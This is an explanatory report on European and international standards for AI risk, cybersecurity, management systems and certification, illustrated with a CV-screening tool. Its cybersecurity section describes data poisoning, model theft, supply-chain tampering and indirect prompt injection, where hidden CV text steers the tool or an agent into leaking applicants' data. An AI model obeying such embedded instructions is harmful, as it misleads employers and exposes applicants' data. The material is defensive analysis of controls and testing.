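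Suppose the tool assesses 10,000 applicants a year who have a career break and whom it would recommend without one. Spending €40,000 to reduce their rejection rate from 15% to 2% would prevent 1,300 rejections in the first year, at about €31 each. Reducing the rate from 2% to 1% might cost another €400,000 and prevent 100 rejections, at €4,000 each. Under a reasonableness test, the provider should clearly make the first change but might not have to make the second.

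This approach gives an auditor something to check, but it has limits in cases of discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998) that employers cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. A provider can therefore consider cost when choosing how to comply with the law, but shouldn't use it to decide whether to comply.

The draft somewhat restricts the provider's discretion. It defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", not by what the company can afford, and an annex covers objective evidence for the criteria. Under the AI Act's recitals (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers should regularly review their risk management and justify and document their decisions. An authority could therefore ask why the provider chose 3%.

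Companies can also separate the people who take risks from those who check them. The EU's code for general-purpose models requires this for models that pose systemic risks. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The CV tool's provider could do the same, so that the manager with a sales target doesn't also approve the limit, though everyone involved might still work for the same company.

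Publishing the criteria would be a stronger check. Employers could then see that one provider accepts 3% and another 1%, and a carers' organisation could challenge both. Regulators could also set a default limit for hiring tools and require any provider that exceeds it to explain why. This would allow exceptions for unusual jobs without letting each company choose its own starting point.

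## Cybersecurity codes for AI

A provider can estimate how often its CV tool will reject a good applicant by accident. How often attacks will succeed is harder to estimate, because attackers look for weaknesses and can keep trying. Suppose a dishonest applicant has a 1% chance of tricking the tool with any one application. If the applicant sends 50 applications and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

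Several bodies have written codes and standards on protecting AI systems from attack. The main European one in force is EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted in December 2025. It began as a British code of practice.

### What AI adds to software security

AI systems have the weaknesses of ordinary software, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. They also have weaknesses of their own, because their behaviour comes from data as well as code.

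In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. If the CV tool's provider retrains it on recruiters' decisions, an attacker who can insert false decisions into the records could make it favour graduates of one college. An engineer who finds a faulty line of code can correct it, but removing the effect of bad data usually means finding the false records and training the model again.

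Language models have a further problem because they receive both the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV as text, so a sentence in the CV addressed to the model may influence it. The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), calls this indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker embeds instructions in data that the system later processes.

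Attackers may also want the model itself. They can copy the file if they break into the provider's servers, or query the model many times and train an imitation on its outputs. Queries can sometimes reveal information about people in the training data, in this case past applicants.

Finally, few providers build everything themselves. The CV tool's provider might start with a language model from one company and buy sample CVs from another. An attacker could have tampered with either before the provider received it, and inspecting a model's billions of numerical settings is unlikely to reveal the tampering.

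### The 72 provisions of EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) has 13 principles grouped into five life-cycle phases. The principles have 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should".

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
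| Development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | Communication with users and others | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 49 | 23 |

Almost four-fifths of the provisions fall under design and development, although some, such as the duty to have an incident plan, matter mostly after launch. Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. This seems to be a weakness, since attackers will keep inventing new methods after the provider finishes the design.

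ETSI divides the duties among three main roles:

| Role | In the CV example | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The provider | Record where public training data came from; supply security updates where possible |
| System operator | The employer | Test the tool before using it; tell recruiters about its limitations |
| Data custodian | Whoever controls the data | Make sure the tool's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data |

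One organisation can have several roles. A provider that also runs the tool online for employers would probably be both developer and system operator. Data custodians have the least to do. Only five provisions give them a task by name, and they share four of those with other roles. ETSI lists them among those primarily responsible for securing the supply chain, but none of the six supply chain provisions gives them a task.

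ETSI hardly covers applicants. The recruiters are "end-users", and another group, "affected entities", covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, that definition excludes anyone the tool rejects, despite the group's name. The British code has the same wording, which may be a drafting mistake. It makes little practical difference, because the only provision that mentions affected entities recommends supporting them when there is a security incident.

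Some of the requirements are easy to check. Developers and operators have to "publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy", which tells outsiders how to report a security flaw. An auditor can look for this policy on their websites. Developers who share parts of a model have to release cryptographic hashes, which show whether anyone has altered a file.

Other requirements are much vaguer. Developers and operators must ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI doesn't specify which attacks, or how often a system may fail, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. Operators may also weigh the cost of security controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", so an employer that tolerates a lot of risk could do very little.

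In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Issy Hall, an official at the UK's technology department, called the provisions "clear, testable requirements". That description fits the provision on disclosure policy but not the duty to withstand attacks. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for help with assessment. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

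### A CV that contains hidden instructions

Suppose an applicant puts text in a CV telling the language-model version of the tool to recommend them. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in any provision, so an auditor would have to rely on more general ones:

| Purpose | Provision | Strength | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 5.1.2-2 | Shall | Design the system to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs |
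| Prevention | 5.1.2-6 | Shall | Give it only the permissions on other systems that it needs |
| Prevention | 5.2.1-4.1 | Shall | Check and clean data and inputs |
| Testing | 5.2.5-1 | Shall | Developer tests security before release |
| Testing | 5.2.5-2 | Shall | Operator tests before deployment |
| Testing | 5.2.5-4.1 | Should | Developer checks that outputs don't give users unintended influence |
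| Logging | 5.4.2-1 | Shall | Operator logs system and user actions |
| Logging | 5.4.2-2 | Should | Operator analyses the logs |

The provider could clean its inputs by having the software compare the text it extracts from a CV with what a person would see on the page, and send any mismatch to a recruiter. This would catch only some attempts.

The provision on permissions limits the damage when an attempt succeeds. If the tool can only write a recommendation, the worst result is probably an undeserved interview. But an agent that can read every applicant's file and send email might follow a hidden instruction to disclose other people's data. An agent that only schedules interviews doesn't need access to all those files.

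To test the tool, the provider could adapt the career-break experiment by adding an instruction to CVs that the tool rejects and counting how many it then recommends. The result would apply only to the instructions tried, so the provider should keep adding new ones. The provision closest to this test, 5.2.5-4.1, is only a recommendation and concerns influence by operators and end-users, not by outsiders such as applicants. Retesting after a major update is also only a recommendation.

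An employer could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs, even though someone who read them might notice the applicant who applied 50 times. ETSI also doesn't specify whether the logs should include the text of each CV. Without that text, an investigator could see that the tool made a strange recommendation but not why. Keeping the text would help but would mean storing more personal data.

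### From a British code to a European standard

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published joint guidelines for developing secure AI. The UK government drew on them to draft a code and consulted on the draft between May and August 2024. According to the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents endorsed the plan for a code and a global standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not measure support across industry as a whole.

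The British government published the voluntary code on 31 January 2025 as the intended basis for an ETSI standard. Less than three months later, ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification, TS 104 223. National standards bodies then considered a European version from September to December. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls this process rigorous and reports feedback from more than 30 countries. But the European standard has the same number of principles (13) and items (72) as the specification, and much of its wording is identical to the British code's.

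The UK had used this route before, for connected devices such as cameras and smart speakers. It published a code with 13 guidelines in October 2018. ETSI turned the code into a specification in February 2019 and into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Parliament passed a law on connected devices in 2022, and the law's security duties took effect in April 2024. Some countries also base their device security labels on the standard and recognise each other's labels.

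The British law covers only a small part of EN 303 645. Manufacturers may not use universal default or easily guessable passwords, must tell people how to report security flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. They can comply by meeting the matching provisions of the standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explains that the standard targets elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses and lets manufacturers choose their own solutions. A separate ETSI specification describes how to assess a device.

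The duties that became law are easy to enforce. An inspector can buy two cameras and check whether they have the same password. EN 304 223 has similar provisions on reporting flaws and supplying updates, so a future law on AI could easily include them. But language models have no fix for hidden instructions as simple as replacing a default password with a unique one. If the UK took the same approach to AI, its law might not cover attacks specific to AI.

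### Other standards and guidance on AI security

By early December 2026, several other documents covered the same ground or were about to:

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Requirements for high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats to AI systems | Published on 14 October 2026 |
| NIST's cybersecurity profile | Application of its general security framework to AI | Preliminary draft of December 2025; comments under review |
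| NIST's control overlays | Security controls for five uses of AI | Concept paper and one outline |

The draft prEN 18282 follows Article 15(5) of the AI Act closely. It has separate measures for poisoned data, poisoned models, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For each, the provider has to consider how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The draft also has clauses on acceptance criteria and on red-team testing, for which ISO and IEC are preparing a separate standard. The clause on threats to generative models is only about a page long, although many new products use such models.

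CEN and CENELEC leave ordinary IT security to other standards. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but it makes the quality of the justification very important.

The German enquiry on the draft standard prEN 18282 closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). To speed up work on the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed AI standards to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. If a standard skips the vote, comments from the enquiry can affect only the next version. A security expert who found a gap in the draft might therefore have to wait for a revision.

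ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), describes the consequences of attacks and how organisations can detect and mitigate them. Both developers and users can apply it. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so it would help the CV tool's provider plan its defences but wouldn't give an auditor much to certify.

NIST's profile builds on its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes for managing security risks. The profile covers protecting AI systems, countering attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence. Only the first concerns the security of the CV tool. NIST held three working sessions on the profile in spring 2026, and *Cyber AI Profile* still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

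The control overlays should be more specific. Each will adapt selected controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, for a particular use. The CV tool's classifier would come under predictive AI, the language-model version under generative AI, and the version that sends invitations under single agents. The other two overlays are for groups of agents and for AI developers. So far, only the predictive AI overlay has a detailed outline, which dates from January 2026.

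These documents may be hard to find because a presidential order of September 2026 required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed one project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, though it also covers ordinary predictive models.

In November, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks and defences that focuses on agents, with comments due by 18 December. Shared terms would help auditors compare test results, since two testers who report "prompt injection" may have tried quite different attacks.

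### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity

A provider that follows EN 304 223 can't rely on the presumption of conformity, the rule that meeting a harmonised standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers. A European Standard gives this presumption only if the Commission requested the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 at the Commission's request and included the usual annex on the AI Act. EN 304 223, which came from the British code, has no such annex and lists the AI Act only as an informative reference. Its entry in the catalogue of Estonia's standards body, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives "None" under "Directives or regulations".

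ETSI says that EN 304 223 can support the AI Act's security provisions, and cites a mapping between its work and the Act that it published in May 2025, seven months before the standard (ETSI, 2025). Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, described the mapping in a presentation as a search for gaps in ETSI's work plan. The mapping may help a provider organise its evidence, but it has no legal effect, so the provider would still have to show that its measures satisfy Article 15. The provider could use its work under EN 304 223 as part of that evidence.

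### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act offers another way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. It sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI product within its scope counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if the product and the manufacturer's procedures meet the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act requires. Article 12 doesn't cover the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

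Whether the CV tool is in scope depends largely on how the provider sells it. A program that employers install would generally be in scope, while a service they use only through a website generally would not, so two providers with the same model could have different duties.

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. If hidden instructions sometimes work on all language models, a provider can hardly claim not to know of the problem. It would probably have to argue that its other controls, such as narrow permissions and a recruiter's review, prevent anyone from exploiting it in practice.

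As adopted, the law required manufacturers to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities in September 2026, with most other duties to follow in December 2027.

### Whether security baselines reduce incidents

The best-known evidence concerns ordinary IT. The UK government has reported that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. That is encouraging, but organisations that adopt the controls may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose a scheme has no effect, and careful firms make two claims per 100 firms each year while careless ones make 20. If all the careful firms join and none of the careless ones do, members will still make 90% fewer claims than non-members.

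It is too early to tell whether the British security law for connected devices has reduced incidents. The law has applied only since April 2024, and many older devices are still in use. For AI, no published study appears to have compared incidents between organisations that follow EN 304 223 and those that don't.

Some of the evidence from ordinary IT probably carries over to AI. For example, the usual defences should work against a thief who uses a stolen password to copy a model. The ISO abstract in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* describes established cybersecurity practices as essential for AI.

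The evidence is much weaker for attacks specific to AI. A software update can often fix a known flaw completely, but a model that ignores one hidden instruction may follow another. ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after organisations apply controls.

Measuring the effect of EN 304 223 on incidents would take a large study. If 2% of organisations normally had a serious AI security incident each year and the standard halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Independent testers could get results sooner by running the same attacks on CV tools from providers that follow the standard and from providers that don't, and comparing how often the attacks succeed.

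## Management systems and how certificates are issued

The standards on bias, risk and security all depend on someone at the provider doing the work, keeping the records and repeating the tests after an update. Management system standards cover who does this, what they must document and who checks them. The two main standards for AI are ISO/IEC 42001, which any organisation can use, and EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC wrote for providers under the AI Act and published in July 2026.

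### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it, so the CV tool's provider and a hospital that buys the tool could each get a certificate.

The organisation first works out its context: what it uses AI for, which laws apply, who has an interest in the results and whether climate change is relevant. It then sets the scope, meaning the activities and AI systems the management system will cover. Top management adopts an AI policy and gives people the authority to run the system and report on it.

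In the next stage, planning, the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and assesses risks to itself, to individuals and to society. It also has to assess how each AI system could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse, and consider the results in its risk assessment. A designated manager approves any remaining risk.

The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. An annex lists 38, such as recording where data came from and planning how to tell users about incidents. The organisation doesn't have to use all of them, and it can add its own. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out.

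One of the 38 controls gives interested parties a way to report harm from an AI system. The CV tool's provider might leave it out, arguing that its customers are employers, not applicants. An auditor could challenge that reasoning, but if the auditor accepted it, the provider could be certified without giving rejected applicants a way to complain.

Once the management system is running, the organisation audits itself at planned intervals, and top management reviews the results. When something goes wrong, the organisation has to deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check that any fix worked. For example, if the provider's rules require the 400-CV career-break test after every update, and an internal auditor finds that nobody ran it after last month's update, the provider has to find out why. If the rules didn't require the test, the auditor might have nothing to report.

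### How EN 18286 differs

In EN 18286, quality means complying with the AI Act, whereas it usually includes satisfying customers. The October 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), expressly contrasts its approach with that of ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management. The difference matters for hiring tools because the customers are employers, who could be happy with a tool that wrongly rejects carers.

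ISO/IEC 42001 also covers effects on individuals, but it leaves more to the organisation. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the European standard may not allow arbitrary decisions by the provider, such as selecting from ISO/IEC 42001's list of controls. Under the draft, a provider needs a strategy for meeting every applicable essential requirement of the AI Act, from risk management to cybersecurity. It may use a harmonised standard, another standard or its own technical solution.

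The draft also covers the product after sale, with clauses on suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring and serious incidents. A breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by the CV tool could be one. The draft defines a complaint as any statement that the system breaks the rules or has caused harm, and doesn't limit who can make it.

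An informative annex to the draft describes how to consult people about fundamental rights but doesn't itself require providers to consult anyone. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the published version still covers this consultation and the impact on affected persons.

Following EN 18286 brings a presumption of conformity, mainly with the Act's article on quality management. This has been available since October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which seems too strong, because the CV tool still has to meet the separate requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight.

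Buyers could easily confuse the two standards. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that Europe has also adopted the international one as EN ISO/IEC 42001. The "EN" doesn't make it a harmonised standard for the AI Act.

### From accreditor to certificate

Certification bodies, rather than ISO or IEC, issue certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certification body called Schellman. The US-based ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman and belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditors.

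Britain's national accreditor approved its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, only in January 2026, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. Before then, a British buyer who wanted an accredited certificate had to look for one backed by a foreign accreditor.

Companies sometimes confuse certification with accreditation. Workday (2025), which sells personnel software, announced that it had achieved "ISO 42001 accreditation", but it had a certificate. Accreditation is for certification bodies and laboratories.

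The general rules for certifying management systems are in ISO/IEC 17021-1. In the first stage of the audit, the auditors read the company's documents, check the scope and decide whether the company is ready. In the second stage, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own procedures and whether those procedures work. The company has to correct major failures before it gets a certificate, but for minor ones it only needs a plan to correct them. Someone outside the audit team decides whether to issue the certificate.

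A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, according to the AWS security blog. Buyers can often check whether a certificate is still valid. The Swiss certification body SQS, for example, gives each certificate a registration number that anyone can look up online, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*.

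### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers management systems of every kind, so an auditor could satisfy it without knowing anything about machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for AI. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
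- four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three full management system audits, within the past five years

One year is not much experience for someone judging how a company tests language models. ISO/IEC partly make up for this by requiring the team as a whole to cover the AI systems in scope. Between them, the auditors must know all 38 controls and understand bias and impact assessment. If there are signs of serious harm to people, they must also be able to trace these to the part of the management system responsible. For example, if the CV tool had rejected hundreds of carers, the auditors should be able to find out which review missed the problem.

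Team leaders need experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, audits of information security systems can count instead, presumably because few people had audited three AI management systems by 2025.

### What a certificate covers

Automation Anywhere, which makes software for automating office work, has published its certificate. The certificate, issued by the certification body A-LIGN (2025), covers all the AI-based automation products, platforms and solutions the company delivers to customers. Its scope explicitly includes agents, the company's own models, and language models it accesses through services such as Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex.

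The certificate covers how Automation Anywhere manages its use of other firms' models, but not how those firms trained them. The description of products covers only what customers receive, so it wouldn't include a separate AI tool that Automation Anywhere might use to screen its own job applicants.

Other scopes are narrower. AWS's first certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models. AWS warns customers that they aren't "automatically certified by association", so a CV tool built on Bedrock would need its own certificate. Anthropic lists its certificate on a page about its commercial products and refers users of its consumer products to another page.

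A certificate can also cover a company in several roles. Eightfold's *Certified, recognized, trusted* describes one that covers the hiring software company's work developing AI, providing it to others and using third-party AI. An employer would learn from the certificate that an auditor had looked at all three activities, but not whether Eightfold's software recommends women as often as men.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. Buyers should ask for that statement, because two certified companies may have chosen different controls. The certificate must also state that it doesn't authorise product labelling. A provider that put an ISO/IEC 42001 trust mark on its CV tool would therefore be misusing the certificate, although CEPA calls the standard AI's first "global trust mark".

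The certification body EY CertifyPoint is unusually frank about these limits. On a certificate it issued to Workday under ISO 27018, a privacy standard for cloud services, it explains that it works from samples and doesn't offer "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

### Organisations, products, tests and people

Four international standards govern different kinds of checks, and a provider could use all of them for one tool.

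| Standard | Who follows it | What they issue | What it could show about the CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Certificate for an organisation | The provider reviews bias on schedule |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certificate for a product | Version 4.2 met a minimum recall of 75% |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Test report | Recall was 80% on the laboratory's 1,000 CVs |
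| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of people | Certificate for a person | The provider's bias specialist passed an examination |

A product certificate would usually be more useful to an applicant than a certificate for the provider, but it takes more preparation. Someone must first write a scheme, which is a set of rules covering what the product must achieve, how to test it and how long the result stays valid. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product scheme to take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account, so that the certifier needn't repeat the same checks.

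The international committee for AI has been drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework to guide people who design schemes for AI systems. Someone would still have to write a scheme for hiring tools.

Private organisations have already started their own certification schemes. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses AI products against criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE also offers individuals a qualification under the same name, so a buyer who sees it in a brochure should check whether it refers to the product or to someone on the provider's staff.

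AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is a standard for AI agents, such as the version of the CV tool that sends out invitations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created it, also insures agents. Certification combines an audit of the provider's policies with technical tests, including attempts to make the agent misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, and the provider has to repeat the tests every quarter to keep it.

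Insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because insurers lose money when certified agents cause harm. But the company also needs customers, and it didn't put its standard through the national votes that ISO and IEC require.

### A self-certification of emotion recognition software

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took their own facial emotion recognition system through an assessment from start to finish. The system came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from a German research organisation. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They checked only fairness and reliability. Other areas also carried medium risk, but the researchers didn't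 have time to assess them.

The researchers rebuilt the original software because nobody was maintaining it. The rebuilt model picked the right one of four emotions 54% of the time. In further tests, its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess. This low confidence was not apparent from the accuracy figures in the documentation. The researchers then trained a larger model on more varied photographs and repeated the assessment.

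| Measure | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not reported | 70% and 66% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | Not reported | 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not reported | 46% |

The accuracy figures for the two models come from different data, so they aren't strictly comparable. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model satisfied the catalogue in both areas. It exceeded their 60% minimum for accuracy, and they considered a gap of almost eight points between racial groups acceptable.

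Their verdict on fairness is generous. The model was wrong more often than right for people aged 70 and over, and they accepted this because older people weren't the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that other uses would require a fix before certification. The rise in confidence isn't clearly an improvement either, because a model that is 79% confident and 68% accurate is overconfident if both figures cover the same predictions.

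The exercise improved the software. Questions about fairness led the researchers to add information on sex, race and age, which the original data lacked. Much of the documentation came out of the development work. But the exercise fell well short of legal conformity with the AI Act. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the Act was final, and the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard. The Act also requires a quality management system, monitoring after sale and a formal declaration of conformity. Emotion recognition is also one of the few uses for which a provider needs a notified body unless it applies harmonised standards, and none were available in January 2026.

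### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor sees

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses the certification body and pays it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises this as a potential threat to impartiality, since a body that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one.

ISO/IEC 42006 deals mainly with conflicts of interest that arise when a certification body also sells other services. The body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not do their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work. It may teach public courses and check whether a client is ready for an audit.

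Checking a client's readiness is hard to separate from giving advice. BSI (2025) offers companies a voluntary "pre-certification assessment" that it describes as advisory. The rules allow this if the only purpose is to establish the scope and the client's readiness. But an assessor who tells the CV tool's provider that it has no procedure for reporting concerns has more or less advised it to write one.

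Some certification bodies, such as DQS, state that they don't design or implement the systems they certify. Consultants do that work instead, and they advertise speed. E Com Security Solutions claims that every client it guided got an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the first attempt, and that its whole service typically takes two weeks. If this advertising is accurate, auditors are certifying systems that have hardly been used. A company can write policies and hold one internal audit in two weeks, but it can't show in that time that it investigates complaints or keeps testing after updates.

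One remedy is to stop certification bodies from competing by offering shorter audits, and ISO/IEC 42006 has a mandatory annex on audit time. A stronger remedy would be to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. When auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks, they reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. An accreditor or regulator could try something similar for AI, but it would need enough qualified auditors.

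An auditor's independence is of limited use without enough access to information. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body asks before the audit whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. The body then decides whether it can still audit adequately. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access, with safeguards for trade secrets.

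This gives the auditor some leverage but doesn't guarantee that they can examine the model. The CV tool's provider could refuse to show applicants' CVs for privacy reasons, and the auditor might accept test reports instead. In the emotion recognition study, an auditor with only the accuracy reports would have missed the low confidence. Letting auditors submit their own test cases would solve much of this problem without giving them the source code or anyone's personal data.

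### Updates after certification

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate stays valid when a provider updates its model. The provider must control planned changes, review the effects of unintended ones and reassess risks when a change is significant. However, the provider largely decides which changes are significant, and the next outside audit may be almost a year away.

If the provider updates the CV tool every month and skips the bias test once, an auditor who examines the records of three of the 12 updates at random has a 75% chance of missing the lapse. Asking for a list of all 12 updates with their test dates would take little longer and would reveal it.

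The problem is more serious for a product certificate, because the test result applies only to the version tested. AIUC-1 limits the age of results by requiring tests to be repeated every quarter. But if a product is updated monthly, two new versions could still reach employers between tests.

Another approach is to agree in advance which changes are acceptable. The draft of EN 18286 uses the AI Act's concept of a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. The provider could state at the outset that it will retrain the CV tool monthly and keep recall above 75% for both men and women. An update within those limits wouldn't normally need a new assessment, but adding a feature that selects employees for promotion would, because it changes the tool's intended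 purpose.

Advance plans don't help when a supplier makes the change. If the provider rents its language model from another company, that company may alter the model without warning. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to control products and services they get from outside, which the provider could do by running a fixed set of CVs through the tool every week. It could also negotiate a contract that guarantees notice of changes. Certifiers could print the model version and test date on product certificates, so that employers could compare them with the version they are using.

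## How new the standards are and how widely they are used

Few providers have a certificate, so few have had to worry about updating a certified tool. Most of the standards are also very new. As of July 2026, SC 42, the international committee for AI, had published 44 documents and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. JTC 21, its European counterpart, had published 18 and was working on 35. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* puts ISO's whole catalogue at 25,703 standards and related documents, about 580 times as many as SC 42 has published.

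| Year | Main documents published |
|---|---|
| 2021 | ISO/IEC TR 24027 (bias) |
| 2022 | ISO/IEC 22989 (terminology), TS 4213 (classifier tests) |
| 2023 | ISO/IEC 23894 (risk guidance), NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (management systems) |
| 2024 | ISO/IEC TS 12791 (reducing bias), IEEE 7003 (bias) |
| 2025 | ISO/IEC 42005 (impact assessment), ISO/IEC 42006 (rules for certifiers), TS 42119-2 (risk-based testing), EN 304 223 (security) |
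| 2026 | EN 18286 (quality management), ISO/IEC 27090 (security threats) |

An auditor can use fewer of these publications than the totals suggest. Portail Qualité lists five major publications from JTC 21. Three are Technical Reports, which can't contain requirements. The other two are EN 18286 and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The European texts on bias, risk and datasets, which matter most for the CV tool, were all still drafts.

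### Counting certificates

Companies can follow a test method such as TS 4213 without telling anyone, so it is hard to count how many do. New York's bias audits are an exception because employers have to post them, though researchers found few. Certificates provide a count for management systems.

The main source is the ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates from accredited certification bodies. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announced that the latest edition, with figures for 31 December 2025, includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. Global ACI is the accreditors' association that replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). The survey is the best source for the number of certificates, because the figures that companies quote are unofficial and rough.

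ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, wrote that fewer than 500 organisations worldwide held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in early 2026. The training company NovelVista cited "industry compilations" suggesting about 350 by mid-2026. LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the newly certified Malaysian company Aventra, gave fewer than 400 in October.

All three companies benefit if the certificate looks rare, and a compilation of public announcements would miss organisations that never announced their certificates. But the certifier BSI (2026) also wrote in April that only a small number of organisations had been certified, and in August KPMG Canada still described itself as one of the first professional services firms in Canada with a certificate.

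The 2024 survey found 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*. If there are about 400 certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, there are roughly 240 information security certificates for each AI certificate. Even ten times as many AI certificates would be only about 4% of the information security total.

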